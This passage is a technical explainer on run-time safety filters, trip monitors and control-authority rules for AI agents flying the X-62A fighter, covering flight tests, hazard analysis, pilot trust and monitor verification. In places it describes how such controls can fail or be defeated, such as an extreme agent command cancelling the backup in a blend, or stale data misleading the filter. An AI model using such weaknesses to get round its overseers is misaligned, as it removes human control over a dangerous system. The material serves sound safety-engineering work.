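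A cautious value of 0.2 fixes this case but makes the aircraft pull out much too early. The same dive now reaches the edge at 625 metres, more than twice the height the pull-out needs. The value also fails in a 45-degree dive, where the edge is at 884 metres and the filter's condition requires 5.8 g. The aircraft could recover from there at 4 g, losing 590 metres, but no permitted command satisfies the condition, so the mathematical guarantee no longer applies.

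Capping the filter's output or relaxing the condition also removes the guarantee, according to the 2024 simulation study. The study's controllers have no formal protection against excessive commands. Instead, the engineers tuned them until the commands stayed reasonable in simulation.

In principle, the exact answer is the solution of the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, a partial differential equation that accounts for every permitted command from every state. But computers normally solve it on a grid of states, and even the simplified model of the X-62A has far too many states for that.

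### Simulating a backup manoeuvre

The filter simulates an escape from the aircraft's present state to check whether one is still possible, so it doesn't need a list of every safe state. Singletary and colleagues use this method in Guardrails, the filter they flew on the X-62A.

The engineers design a backup manoeuvre that respects every cap on the commands. Many times a second, the filter takes the aircraft's current state and simulates flying that manoeuvre for the next $T$ seconds. It then records the smallest margin along the way:

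$$h_I(x) = \min\left\{\,h_b(\text{final state}),\ \min_{0\le t\le T} h(\text{state at time } t)\right\}.$$

$h$ is the distance inside the limits, and $h_b$ indicates whether the manoeuvre ends somewhere the aircraft can stay. If $h_I$ is positive, the aircraft has a safe way out that it can fly. For the 30-degree dive, a 4 g pull-out loses 278 metres, plus about 60 metres while the load factor builds. At 400 metres above the floor, $h_I$ is therefore about 60 metres.

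If the aircraft follows the backup manoeuvre from a state where $h_I$ is positive, it stays within the limits for $T$ seconds and reaches a state from which the backup keeps it safe indefinitely. There is therefore always at least one permitted command that keeps the aircraft in the set, which the barrier formula could not guarantee.

A poorly chosen backup manoeuvre makes the set smaller than it needs to be. If a 4 g pull-out would clear the floor and the chosen manoeuvre would not, the filter intervenes earlier than necessary. This is conservative, but it takes usable airspace away from the agent.

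Choosing a backup manoeuvre is harder for an aeroplane than for many robots. An earlier version of Guardrails brought a quadrotor drone flying at more than 100 kilometres per hour to a stop before it crossed a virtual wall. An F-16 has to keep moving, so Singletary and colleagues chose a 180-degree turn at constant height, in whichever direction is shorter, to take the aircraft away from a geofence (an airspace boundary that exists only in software). They tuned the turn in simulation and asked pilots how it felt.

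At 250 metres per second and 60 degrees of bank, the half-turn takes 46 seconds. With an illustrative time step of 0.05 seconds, one prediction takes about 920 steps. Making 20 predictions a second therefore takes fewer than 20,000 steps a second, which is very little work for a modern computer.

The backup turn ends with the aircraft flying straight away from the boundary, which is safe only if there is no other boundary on that side. In a closed test area, a backup that ends in a continuous circle would be safer. When the aircraft meets the boundary head-on, the left and right turns are equally short, so a small change of heading could reverse the turn. The proof assumes that the backup command changes continuously with the aircraft's state, so the software should keep to one direction once it has picked it.

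### Blending the agent's command with the backup

A quadratic programme could use $h_I$, but it would need to know how $h_I$ changes with each part of the aircraft's state. For a model with eight variables, that means tracking 64 extra quantities along the simulated path. Guardrails avoids the calculation by mixing the two commands:

$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{agent}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta\max(0,\,h_I)}.$$

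The constant $\beta$ sets how close to the edge of the safe set the backup takes over. Far inside the set, $\lambda$ is almost zero and the agent has almost full control. On the edge, $\lambda$ is one and only the backup command reaches the aircraft.

In the following example, $\beta$ is 0.01 per metre, the agent pushes towards the floor with a 0.5 g command, and the backup pulls 4 g.

| Margin $h_I$ | Backup's share $\lambda$ | Command to the aircraft |
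|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 0.01 | 0.5 g |
| 300 m | 0.05 | 0.7 g |
| 100 m | 0.37 | 1.8 g |
| 50 m | 0.61 | 2.6 g |
| 0 m | 1 | 4.0 g |

If the agent keeps pushing the nose down, the aircraft levels off 195 metres above the floor. At that height the backup's share of the control is 14 percent, and the mixture of the two commands equals 1 g. The agent still has most of the control, but it cannot take the aircraft any lower.

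The aircraft may also oscillate around that height. Below it, the mixture exceeds 1 g and pushes the aircraft up, and above it, the mixture is less than 1 g and lets the aircraft sink. The oscillation is almost undamped and has a period of about 28 seconds in this example. Doubling $\beta$ would halve the unused space but shorten the period. The barrier formula damps the motion because it includes the descent rate.

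Blending is also less selective than the quadratic programme. If the agent is already pulling 2 g to climb away from the floor at a margin of 100 metres, the filter still mixes in the backup and commands 2.7 g. In a turn, the two commands can cancel. If the agent commands a left roll at 60 degrees per second and the backup commands a right roll at the same rate, an equal blend produces no roll, and the aircraft continues towards the boundary until the backup's share is large enough to turn it away.

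For the same reason, the agent's command needs a cap before it is mixed with the backup's. If the backup has 90 percent of the control and commands 4 g, but a fault makes the agent command minus 30 g, the result is only 0.6 g. The agent has cancelled most of the backup's command with 10 percent of the control. Singletary and colleagues rule this out in their proof by assuming that both commands stay within their permitted ranges.

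### The September 2024 flights

The Guardrails team tested the filter on the X-62A in five flights between 9 and 20 September 2024. As far as Singletary and colleagues know, no control barrier function had controlled a full-size fixed-wing aircraft before. The flights covered 14 test points, which combined limits on load factor, altitude and position. A human pilot supplied all the commands, with instructions to try to break the limits.

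The simplest test limited the load factor command to between 0.2 and 4 g. The pilot pulled hard on the stick, asking for far more than 4 g, but the command that reached the aircraft never exceeded that limit.

The altitude test had a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet. The pilot started just below 21,000 feet, tried to climb through the ceiling and then tried to descend through the floor. The aircraft stayed within both limits. The backup never took complete control, and its share of control quickly fell to zero when the pilot turned away from the ceiling.

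In the geofence test, the filter had to command roll as well as load factor. The pilot flew straight at the boundary. After about 25 seconds the filter's commands began to differ clearly from the pilot's, and the aircraft banked until it was flying parallel to the boundary. The pilot then spent roughly another 25 seconds making aggressive roll inputs towards the forbidden side. During that time $\lambda$ was close to one, so the pilot had almost no control, whereas in the altitude test the team had wanted the pilot to have "partial control authority".

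Later tests combined the limits. In one, the pilot approached the geofence with the nose about five degrees down, to reach the boundary and the floor at the same time. The filter banked the aircraft to about 60 degrees and commanded between 1 and 3 g. The pilot ended the test by taking over after about 140 seconds.

The hardest tests added the 4 g cap. In one, the filter slowly banked the aircraft to 75 degrees to keep it parallel to the geofence, while the pilot tried to roll it the other way. The filter returned control once the pilot flew away from the boundary. The pilot then banked 75 degrees in the opposite direction and flew at the boundary again with the nose down, reaching it and the altitude floor at about the same time. The filter kept the aircraft out of the forbidden airspace and let the pilot pull up from the floor at no more than 4 g. Another test lasted ten minutes and included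 several such runs at the boundary.

These combinations were difficult because turning and pulling up both use the same limited g. A level turn at 75 degrees of bank needs 3.9 g, so a 4 g cap leaves only about 0.04 g of upward force to stop a descent. At 60 degrees of bank, a 4 g pull leaves 1 g for climbing. An aircraft close to both a floor and a fence therefore cannot make its hardest turn and its hardest pull-up at the same time, and a filter has to act earlier than either limit alone would require.

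### How much the 100 percent success rate shows

Singletary and colleagues report a 100 percent success rate on the test points. In the results they show, the aircraft never crossed an altitude limit or a geofence, even when the pilot tried to make it. This is strong evidence that the method can work on a real fighter.

Despite this rate, the load factor overshot the cap by fractions of a g in several tests, for the same reason that a trip threshold needs an overshoot allowance. Such an overshoot is harmless when the cap is 4 g and the airframe can take 9 g. It would matter more if an engineer set the cap close to the airframe's limit and relied on the proof to keep the load factor below that limit.

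In the altitude test, the aircraft also bounced mildly as the pilot kept pushing against the limit for about 50 seconds. Singletary and colleagues attribute this to rapid changes in $\lambda$ as control passed back and forth between the pilot and the backup. A stronger backup or a sharper blend would reduce the bouncing but leave the pilot with less control near the limit, and they chose to preserve the pilot's control. They also found that the filter began to act rather far from the floor, which is consistent with the 195 unused metres in the example.

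Both choices make sense with a human at the controls. A team has less reason to preserve an agent's authority near a limit, so it could accept a sharper blend. But an agent that corrects its flight path many times a second could interact with the filter in ways a human pilot would not, and a bounce that was mild with a human might grow.

The mathematical guarantee applies to a simplified model of the X-62A, which treats the aircraft as a point mass flying in still air with its nose always pointing in its direction of travel. Singletary and colleagues argue that similar simplifications have worked on drones, four-legged robots and hopping robots. The flights support extending that argument to a fighter, at least for gentle limits well inside the flight envelope.

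Wind is the easiest omission to quantify. A wind of 20 metres per second blowing towards a geofence would carry the aircraft 460 metres during the 23 seconds that a quarter-turn takes at 2 g. The filter repeats its prediction from the measured position, so it would account for drift that had already occurred but not for drift still to come. By then the turn might already be as tight as the cap allows. A wider margin at the boundary would cover this.

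Changes in airspeed are more troublesome. A wing's maximum lift is proportional to the square of its airspeed, so an aircraft that slows by 30 percent loses about half of that lift. A simulated recovery that assumes constant speed could then include a harder pull than the wing can produce. This is a practical concern because the team saw speed losses in some tests.

Fourteen test points are also too few to estimate how often the filter would fail. Even if they were a random sample of the situations it will face, 14 successes in a row would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 19 percent, at 95 percent confidence. They were chosen as demonstrations, so they are better evidence of whether the filter works at all than of how reliable it is.

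### A neural network in simulation

The 2024 simulation study is closer to the intended use because its filter supervised a neural network. The network had to hold a given altitude, heading and speed in a simulated X-62A, while the filter had to prevent a collision with another aircraft. The simulation used flight-test data from the real X-62A.

The engineers first compared several filters on a simpler model. In one scenario, another aircraft starts about three kilometres to the side and would hit the controlled aircraft after 25 seconds. A filter based on position and velocity made the controlled aircraft speed up and climb out of the way. In a geofence test, the same filter slowed the aircraft to a stop in mid-air in front of the boundary, which was mathematically valid but impossible for a real aeroplane.

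The filter made this mistake because it couldn't use roll. An aeroplane rolls first, the roll makes it turn, and the turn changes its velocity. The filter's function contained velocity but not bank angle, so rolling had no immediate effect on it and the quadratic programme never asked for any. The engineers corrected this with a technique called backstepping. They worked out the turn rate that would be safe, $R_s$, and subtracted a penalty from the function whenever the actual turn rate $R$ differed from it:

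$$h_b = h - \frac{(R_s - R)^2}{2\mu},$$

where $\mu$ sets the size of the penalty. ($h_b$ here is the new barrier function, not the end-of-manoeuvre check that Guardrails uses.) Rolling now affected the function, and the aircraft turned left to avoid the other aircraft and then right to stay inside two geofences.

This corrected filter then supervised the neural network and changed its commands so that the simulated X-62A avoided the collision. The aircraft also stayed within the simulator's other limits, but only after the engineers had tuned the filter to keep it there. The study calls this a first step and leaves hardware tests for later.

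This simulation was much easier than a dogfight. The network was commanding straight and level flight, and it opposed the filter only because it had no information about the other aircraft. The September 2024 flights used a real aircraft and a human pilot who opposed the filter with more determination, but they did not include an agent. According to Kohler, HAVE HOLIDAYS later combined an agent and safety rules on the real aircraft.

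In principle, the proof behind Guardrails applies to a neural network as well as to a pilot. It requires the commands to stay within their permitted range and not to jump in response to tiny changes in the aircraft's state, and many common networks meet the second requirement. However, the simplified model has no rate limit on the control surfaces, and a dogfighting agent could reverse its commands quickly enough for that limit to matter. At a backup share of 14 percent, the filter still passes on 86 percent of every reversal. If those reversals saturated the actuators, the model's predictions would not include the extra delay. A rate limiter on the agent's command, placed before the blend, would reduce that risk.

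## Deciding who has authority when the layers disagree

A safety filter, a trip monitor and a safety pilot can all respond to the same bad command, and their responses may conflict. For example, the filter may start a hard turn away from another aircraft just as the monitor disengages the agent and the filter, while the safety pilot moves the stick the other way. The control surfaces can follow only one command at a time, so engineers have to decide before the flight which command takes priority.

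Hobbs and colleagues worked through this problem while planning a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash. In the test, an agent flies a crewed wingman aircraft into formation with a human-flown lead aircraft. The filter prevents collisions and keeps the wingman inside the test airspace, while the monitor checks only the wingman's own state.

### Looking for unsafe commands

Hobbs and colleagues used Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which examines the commands and reports that pass between people and machines. It covers accidents caused by broken parts as well as those in which every part works as designed but the combination is dangerous.

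The analysts start with the losses they want to prevent, such as a death or a damaged aircraft, and the hazards that could cause them. They then draw every controller and every signal between them. For each signal, they ask how it could be unsafe, what could cause that, and what requirement would prevent it.

STPA recognises four kinds of unsafe control action. For a filter that should turn the wingman away from the lead, they might look like this:

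| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Provided in the wrong context | The filter turns left when the lead is on the left |
| Not provided when needed | The filter lets the agent keep turning towards the lead |
| Wrong timing | The filter turns away too late to keep the minimum separation |
| Wrong duration | The filter stops turning while the wingman is still closing on the lead |

The six hazards in the Have Leash analysis include losing the test data and failing to carry out the planned test, along with collision. A failed test affects safety because it means another flight, which exposes the crew to danger again.

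### The control selector

The agent does not control the aircraft directly. It sends pitch, roll, yaw and speed commands to the filter, which passes them, unchanged or corrected, to the control selector. The selector also receives the safety pilot's commands, and the monitor determines which of the two sets the selector passes on.

The selector's rule fits in one line:

$$u = \begin{cases} u_{\text{pilot}} & \text{if } P \text{ or } M \text{ or } F,\\ u_{\text{filter}} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

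Here $P$ means that the pilot has asked for control, $M$ that the monitor has found a violation or a fault in itself, and $F$ that the filter has reported a fault or gone silent. These three yes-or-no conditions have eight combinations, and the pilot flies in seven of them. Engineers can test all eight, though they could never test all of the agent's inputs.

The rule lets the pilot take control at any time, but the pilot can't keep the agent in control once the monitor trips, even if the pilot is happy with how the agent is flying. Similarly, the ground station, the lead pilot and the safety pilot can each stop the test for safety without the others' agreement. The safety pilot has the final say on the wingman's safety.

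In the Have Leash design, the pilot's request for control still depends on a monitor that could freeze. A team adopting the design should add a direct line from the pilot's switch to the selector, so that the pilot has the "independent ability to disengage the AI" that Edwards Air Force Base says X-62A safety pilots have.

Giving the pilot control by default also assumes that the pilot can fly. Hobbs and colleagues list loss of consciousness under high g as a possible cause of accidents. They require pilots to check their health before the flight and end the test early if they suspect impairment. That may work for illness or fatigue, but a pilot who blacks out in a hard turn cannot end the test. An automatic recovery that keeps flying the aircraft would be a better fallback in that case.

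### Stale position data, from hazard to fallback

Suppose the two aircraft are flying side by side at 250 metres per second, 300 metres apart, and the minimum separation is 150 metres. The agent banks 60 degrees towards the lead and starts a level turn. At the same moment, the lead's position reports freeze, and the filter keeps using the last position it received.

The wingman's own position keeps updating, so the filter calculates as if the lead had stopped in mid-air and were falling behind. After 2.5 seconds it calculates a distance of about 670 metres, but the true distance is about 247 metres and shrinking by 42 metres per second. The filter passes the agent's turn unchanged because the aircraft appear to be separating.

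This is also roughly the last moment at which the wingman can keep its distance. If it rolls to 60 degrees of bank the other way in one second, then turns away as hard as it turned in, its closest approach to the lead is 150 metres.

The STPA tables trace the case as follows:

| Step | Stale position data |
|---|---|
| Losses | Death or injury, a damaged aircraft, damage on the ground |
| Hazard | The wingman violates the minimum separation |
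| Unsafe control action | The filter provides a command that causes the violation |
| Cause | A fault in the lead's position report |
| Requirement | The filter checks its inputs against their history and the aircraft's limits |
| Fallback | The filter reports that it has failed, and the safety pilot takes control |

If reports arrive 20 times a second, an aircraft at 250 metres per second should move 12.5 metres between them, so a few identical positions in a row show that something is wrong. Hobbs and colleagues also require the lead to sample its position, speed and attitude at the same instant, and both aircraft to set their clocks correctly before take-off. Without a time stamp, the wingman may be unable to use a report that is otherwise correct.

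The filter should not give up after one late report, however. The requirement is for "reasonable tolerance" of small delays, which engineers would have to turn into a number. They could let the filter extend the lead's path at its last known velocity and allow for the lead having turned since. If the lead can accelerate sideways at up to $a$, the error after a delay $\tau$ is at most about

$$e = \tfrac{1}{2}a\tau^2.$$

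If the lead aircraft starts a 2 g turn, the error in its reported position is 8.5 metres after one second and 34 metres after two. Adding 10 metres to the minimum separation would allow for reports up to 1.1 seconds old.

When the filter stops filtering, control has to pass to the pilot automatically. Under one requirement in the STPA tables, the filter only alerts the pilot when an input is unreasonable. In the main text, it sends an error signal that makes the selector switch to the pilot. The automatic switch is safer because an alert alone leaves the agent flying without a working filter until the pilot responds.

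Even so, the pilot has little time. If detection takes 0.2 seconds and the switch takes 0.1, about 2.2 seconds remain before the deadline, and civil guidance allows a manoeuvring pilot about two seconds to respond. The aircraft also keeps turning after the handover, because an F-16 with its stick centred stays banked towards the lead.

Hobbs and colleagues leave the pilot's next action to a contingency plan and suggest options such as loitering, returning to base or maintaining the current flight path. Maintaining the current path would be wrong here because it leads towards the other aircraft. A better plan would have the pilot first roll away from the side where the lead was last known to be.

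### When avoiding a collision would cause a trip

In Have Leash, the monitor has authority over the filter. If the filter pulls 6.5 g to avoid the lead aircraft and the monitor is set to trip at 5.8 g, the monitor disengages the filter partway through the manoeuvre, when the pilot is least prepared to take over.

The filter should not be able to override the monitor, even in an emergency. An override could help if the emergency were real, since a brief overload is less serious than a collision and the trip limits are well below what the airframe can withstand. But the selector has no way to verify that it is real. If bad position data made the filter avoid an aircraft that was somewhere else, the override would switch off the overload protection just when the filter was malfunctioning. It would also put a complicated component in charge of a simple one.

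Keeping the filter within the monitor's limits, as Hobbs and colleagues require, avoids the conflict and means the filter has to act only slightly earlier. In a level turn, ignoring the time to roll and build up load, an aircraft takes 2.5 seconds to move 150 metres sideways at 5 g and 2.2 seconds at 6.5 g. A filter limited to 5 g therefore has to act 0.3 seconds earlier than one allowed 6.5 g. In that time, two aircraft close 13 metres at the closing speed in the stale-data example, or about 160 metres if they meet head-on at a combined 500 metres per second.

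The filter must also work everywhere the monitor lets the aircraft fly. If the monitor allows an angle of attack of up to 25 degrees but the filter's model is accurate only up to 15, the agent can fly between 15 and 25 degrees, where the filter makes bad predictions and the monitor does not trip to end the test.

The monitor also limits roll rate and sideslip, so an avoidance manoeuvre could trip it even within the load-factor limit. Hobbs and colleagues leave open how hard it would be to build all the monitor's limits into the filter, and how far below them the filter must stay. If no command inside the limits is safe, the filter has to alert the safety pilot, who can then use the full F-16 envelope.

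### Start-up, missing signals and changed limits

A filter can keep an aircraft in the safe set only if the aircraft starts there. Before the crew engage the agent, the software must therefore check that the wingman is far enough from the lead and the airspace boundary. Hobbs and colleagues debated where to put this check and chose the crew's interface, so that the crew learn of a bad value before it reaches the filter. The interface must also warn the crew before they switch the filter back on if the aircraft is already too close to either.

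Typing errors need a different defence. If a crew member enters 500, meaning metres, but the filter treats the number as feet, the minimum separation becomes 152 metres. A check for unreasonable values might accept either distance, so the requirement that the display show units clearly is at least as important.

The crew may have to enter a new boundary in flight because conditions on the test range change. Hobbs and colleagues allow this only while the safety pilot is flying, and want an immediate alert if the change is not feasible. For instance, a new boundary 3 km ahead is too close for an aircraft whose 2 g turn has a radius of 3.7 km. If the agent were flying when this boundary was entered, the filter would have no 2 g turn that could keep the aircraft inside it.

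A missing signal does not always give the pilot control. If the agent sends nothing, the filter uses the agent's last command and corrects it as usual. If there was no earlier command, it assumes that the aircraft should continue its present manoeuvre. This prevents one lost message from ending a test, but the requirements don't limit how long it can continue. Repeating a command for a twentieth of a second is harmless, but if the filter repeats a 4 g turn for five seconds, nobody is choosing where the aircraft goes. A short time limit, after which the selector switches to the pilot, would fix this.

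### Replacing the lead with an opponent

Formation flying with a cooperative lead is much easier than a dogfight. The lead in Have Leash stays close to a planned manoeuvre and reports its position. The test is flown in daylight and good weather, with no adversary. In the stale-data example, the filter could tolerate a one-second delay because the lead would be at most 8.5 metres from its predicted position. An opponent who starts a 7 g turn could be 34 metres from the predicted position in the same time. A real enemy would not send position reports, although another test aircraft could.

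Hobbs and colleagues also assume that the pilots or the ground crew will notice whenever conditions fall outside the plan. This is a strong assumption, since unnoticed conditions cause many of the failures the analysis is meant to prevent. The analysis includes a malicious actor taking control of an aircraft among its possible causes, but largely sets that problem aside by assuming an uncontested environment.

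STPA is also qualitative. It can show that stale data might cause a collision, but not how often. The requirements are early work, as Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge, and some details conflict. For example, at one point the filter sends its failure alert along the line that carries the crew's settings to the filter. Analyzing the system before anyone builds it is still useful, because a missing signal is much easier to add to a diagram than to an aircraft.

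### What the safety pilot needs to see

In the Have Leash diagram, the crew receive separate status reports from the agent, filter, monitor and selector. The filter's report shows whether the filter is active, intervening, off or faulty, or whether data is missing. The agent's report can include an explanation of its plan.

The four reports of who is flying can disagree. If the monitor has ordered a switch but the selector has stuck, the monitor may show the pilot as flying when the agent still is. The main display should use the selector's report, because the selector determines which command reaches the aircraft. The other three reports can help explain why the selector switched.

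The pilot also has to know what the filter does not cover. Have Leash includes "soft" constraints, which developers use to train the agent but no software enforces in flight. For example, the wingman should close at less than 10 feet per second when the aircraft are 100 to 300 feet apart, and it should stay out of the turbulent air behind the lead. The filter does not account for that turbulence, so a pilot who sees "filter active" and assumes full protection could let the agent fly into it.

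Another soft constraint keeps the wingman at or below the lead's altitude within 500 feet, so that the safety pilot can see the lead. The analysis is based on the VISTA safety pilot sitting in the front seat, but in the December 2022 AI flights the safety pilot sat in the back. A test team would need to check the view from the back seat before relying on that view to catch bad position data.

Even a correct display may not be enough, because the pilot's job changes so abruptly. *A Rulebook for Surprises* (Search, 2026) describes flight testing uncrewed aircraft designed to fight alongside crewed ones. Search's greatest challenge was the moment when "a single keystroke" changed his job from pilot to something else. A safety pilot has to make the opposite change, from watching to flying, often without choosing when.

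*Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022) describes a display that SoarTech built in virtual reality for a pilot whose aircraft dogfights by itself. A ring was orange when the agent was flying and green when the pilot was, and it stayed in view when the pilot looked around. Another symbol showed the direction and strength of the agent's next manoeuvre a few seconds ahead, with a spoken warning if the manoeuvre would exceed a set g level. Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human–AI Trust* links the company's work to ACE.

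That warning could be especially useful to a safety pilot, who otherwise has to tell a good pull from a dangerous one by feel. But it was not fully working when pilots evaluated the display, and it depends on the agent's developer supplying reliable predictions. An agent that reconsiders its plan several times a second may change it within the next few seconds. Taylor found that the display had to slow its updates to a rate people could follow, which could hide a sudden change of plan.

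### When trust is misplaced

Taylor uses a definition of misplaced trust with three probabilities. $P_{\text{auto}}$ is the agent's chance of doing a task successfully, $P_{\text{man}}$ is the pilot's, and $P_{\text{trust}}$ is the pilot's estimate of the agent's chance. Then

$$\text{overtrust: } P_{\text{trust}} > P_{\text{man}} > P_{\text{auto}}, \qquad \text{undertrust: } P_{\text{trust}} < P_{\text{man}} < P_{\text{auto}}.$$

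Suppose the agent succeeds 80 percent of the time and the pilot 90 percent. A pilot who estimates the agent's success rate at 95 percent will leave it in control when taking over would be better. An estimate of 85 percent is also too high, but the pilot will still make the right choice and take over.

A performance estimate shown to the safety pilot has to measure the right task. SoarTech's display estimated the agent's chance of winning in the next 30 seconds. An agent can have a 75 percent chance of winning while diving towards the altitude floor, so a high estimate could reassure a safety pilot at the wrong time. Pilots found it more clearly useful to have a simpler indicator of whether the agent was attacking, defending or neither, and some wanted it to appear only when the agent was defending.

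Hobbs and Li report that people tend to start by assuming that automation is perfect, then lose trust quickly after it makes a mistake. People may also rely on it more when they are overloaded, so a busy safety pilot could check the agent least in the most demanding part of a fight.

### The ACE trust experiments

ACE researchers needed to know whether pilots would let an agent dogfight while they managed a wider battle. *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith* (Javorsek, 2022), a briefing by a former manager of the programme, describes the basic method. Researchers gave the pilot a mission commander's task during a partly automated dogfight and used eye tracking in the helmet to see how the pilot divided attention between the two.

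Some of the experiments took place in L-29 jet trainers at the University of Iowa, in cockpits with sensors that recorded the pilots' physical responses. According to Aerospace Testing International's *AI-fighter pilot to be tested this year after successful simulations*, a safety pilot in the front seat carried out the AI's control inputs, so that the AI appeared to be flying. This let researchers study trust in flight, under real g-forces, before any agent was ready to fly a jet.

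*Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (Highland, Schnell and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which nine pilots flew nine live scenarios. The researchers measured how the pilots disengaged the agent, how much they cross-checked it and how hard they were working. They validated these measures against the pilots' own ratings and found that the measures could indicate trust in real time. However, the measures could not yet distinguish appropriate trust from too much or too little.

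How often a safety pilot checks the agent doesn't show whether the pilot's trust is justified. A pilot who rarely checks may have learned correctly that the agent is reliable, or may have stopped paying attention. The same problem affects "hours per disengagement", which Javorsek proposes as a measure for combat aircraft by analogy with self-driving cars, because an inattentive pilot would improve the score by missing dangers. Researchers would need to compare each of the pilot's decisions with what the agent was about to do, for instance by simulating what the agent would have done from the moment the pilot took over.

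*Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026) tested a system that helps pilots divide their attention. The pilots did combat-related tasks during live manoeuvres, again with agents that only appeared to be flying. With the system on, they performed the tasks better, their workload fell and their trust in the agent rose. The first two results are encouraging, but higher trust is an improvement only if the pilots had trusted the agent too little before.

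In January 2023 the Test Pilot School also hosted a "Trust Capstone" in simulators to gauge how well pilots and agents were aligned. DARPA planned to follow it with trust flights in the X-62A later that year. Those flights could expose pilots to an agent's direct control inputs, which the L-29 could not. In the L-29 a person made the agent's inputs by hand, and a person cannot reverse the controls many times a second and would presumably refuse to make a dangerous input. The L-29 pilots were therefore judging a smoother and safer agent than the one a safety pilot may have to stop.

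## Validating the monitors before live flight

The test team has to collect evidence on the ground that the trips work before a safety pilot relies on them in the air. The table lists the steps in order. Its numbers are illustrative and continue the earlier example of a trip that fires at 5.8 g to keep the aircraft below 7 g.

| Step | Evidence | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Requirements | A list of limits, delays and permitted error rates | Every hazard has a requirement, and every requirement has a test |
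| 2. Proof or exhaustive test of the monitor's logic | A proof, or a result for every possible input | No input produces a wrong decision |
| 3. Closed-loop simulation | Peak loads and trip counts from random runs | Fewer than 1 missed trip in 10,000, at 95 percent confidence |
| 4. Failure search | The worst cases that search tools can find | The load stays below 7 g in all of them |
| 5. Tests on the real flight computers | Measured delays and responses to faults | The longest delay is at most 0.15 seconds |
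| 6. Ground checks | A record of every trip firing on the parked aircraft | Each fires at its threshold and transfers control |
| 7. Safety review | Independent reviewers' findings and a risk rating | No serious finding remains open |
| 8. Permission to fly | A signed approval that names software versions and limits | The aircraft matches the approval |

A hazard analysis such as the one for Have Leash supplies the requirements. They need numbers, because a team can test whether a monitor disengages the agent within 0.15 seconds but not whether it does so "promptly".

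### Why the monitor is easier to verify than the agent

A load-factor trip has simple logic. Suppose it disengages the agent after two consecutive readings past the threshold and keeps it disengaged until the crew re-engage it. At each sample, the trip has three yes-or-no inputs: whether the reading is past the threshold, whether the data is fresh, and whether the crew have asked to re-engage the agent. It also has three internal states: no recent reading past the threshold, one such reading, and tripped. That makes 24 cases, so engineers can write down the correct response to each and check them all.

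The comparison with the threshold also has a finite number of possible inputs. A 16-bit sensor reading has 65,536 possible values. A trip that accounts for the rate of change compares two readings, which gives about 4.3 billion pairs. At a million pairs per second, a computer can test them all in about 72 minutes.

Engineers cannot test every combination of 200 trips, because each trip is either set or not, which gives about $10^{60}$ combinations. A proof can cover all of them. If the software disengages the agent whenever at least one trip is set, then setting more trips cannot re-engage it. A proof can also cover a whole flight. If a property holds at the start and none of the 24 cases can break it, it holds throughout the flight.

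Software tools can automate much of this work. *Verifying the Safety of a Flight-Critical System* (2015) describes how the avionics manufacturer Rockwell Collins used an automated framework to verify the designs of three aircraft components, including a window manager for a display system.

A neural network has far too many cases to list. In one common type, each unit either passes on its input or outputs zero, so a network of 500 units can have up to $2^{500}$ (about $10^{150}$) patterns of active units. Verification tools can rule out most of these without examining them individually. But they must also follow the aircraft through many time steps, and the uncertainty in their estimates tends to grow with each step.

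*Closing the Loop* (2026) tests tools for such proofs on nine standard problems. In one, the controller has a single hidden layer of 500 units, and the starting states vary by no more than 0.05 in any variable, whereas a dogfighting agent could start from almost anywhere in the flight envelope. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a controller for a taxiing aircraft, but the tools check only whether its output stays close to a simpler linear model's, and passing that check does not establish that the aircraft stays on the taxiway.

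Testing alone cannot fill the gap because, as Hobbs and colleagues note, traditional verification of an autonomous controller may take hundreds of billions of hours of tests. In an update on ACE quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests*, the Pentagon said the team developed its own ways of testing agents "in advance of formal verification methods".

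It is therefore more practical to assume the agent might send any command the limiter allows, and to verify that the monitor can handle all of them. The evidence that the monitor works then doesn't depend on how the agent was trained.

### What a proof leaves out

The proof for the load-factor trip shows that the software disengages the agent after two consecutive readings of 5.8 g or more. But the team wants to know whether the aircraft stays below 7 g, which also depends on the sensor, the timing and the aircraft's response. In the example, the load rises by 0.9 g during the delay and by another 0.3 g afterwards, which uses up the whole margin.

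| Assumption | Actual value | Peak load |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor is accurate | It reads 0.2 g low | 7.2 g |
| The load rises at up to 6 g per second | 8 g per second | 7.3 g |
| The total delay is 0.15 seconds | 0.20 seconds | 7.3 g |
| The overshoot is 0.3 g | 0.5 g | 7.2 g |
| All of the above | All four errors together | 8.1 g |

The monitor's logic works correctly in every row. The team has to check each assumption separately by calibrating the sensor, testing the limiter, timing the real computers, and comparing the aircraft model with flight data.

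Proofs for safety filters involve more assumptions because they include the aircraft's motion. The model in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* neglects the angles of attack and sideslip, as does the model behind Guardrails. That is reasonable for a gentle turn away from a boundary, but much less so for a hard turn in a dogfight, where the angle of attack is large.

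A proof about a design can also miss errors that engineers introduce when they turn the design into code and install it. This is one reason to test the real computers even after a successful proof.

### Counting missed trips and nuisance trips

In a closed-loop simulation, the agent, the monitor and a model of the aircraft run together, so each affects the others as it would in flight. The team uses it to measure two error rates:

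$$p_{\text{miss}} = \frac{\text{missed or late trips}}{\text{runs that needed a trip}}, \qquad r_{\text{nuisance}} = \frac{\text{trips in runs that needed none}}{\text{simulated flight hours}}.$$

To find out which runs needed a trip, the team can simulate each run with the trips on, then again with them off, using the same gusts and sensor noise. If the aircraft exceeds 7 g with the trips off, the run needed a trip. A trip counts as late if it fires but the load still exceeds 7 g.

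If the true missed-trip rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ independent runs without a miss is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below $p$, the team needs enough runs to bring that chance down to 5 percent:

$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

| Missed-trip rate to rule out | Runs needed with no misses | Runs needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
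| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million |

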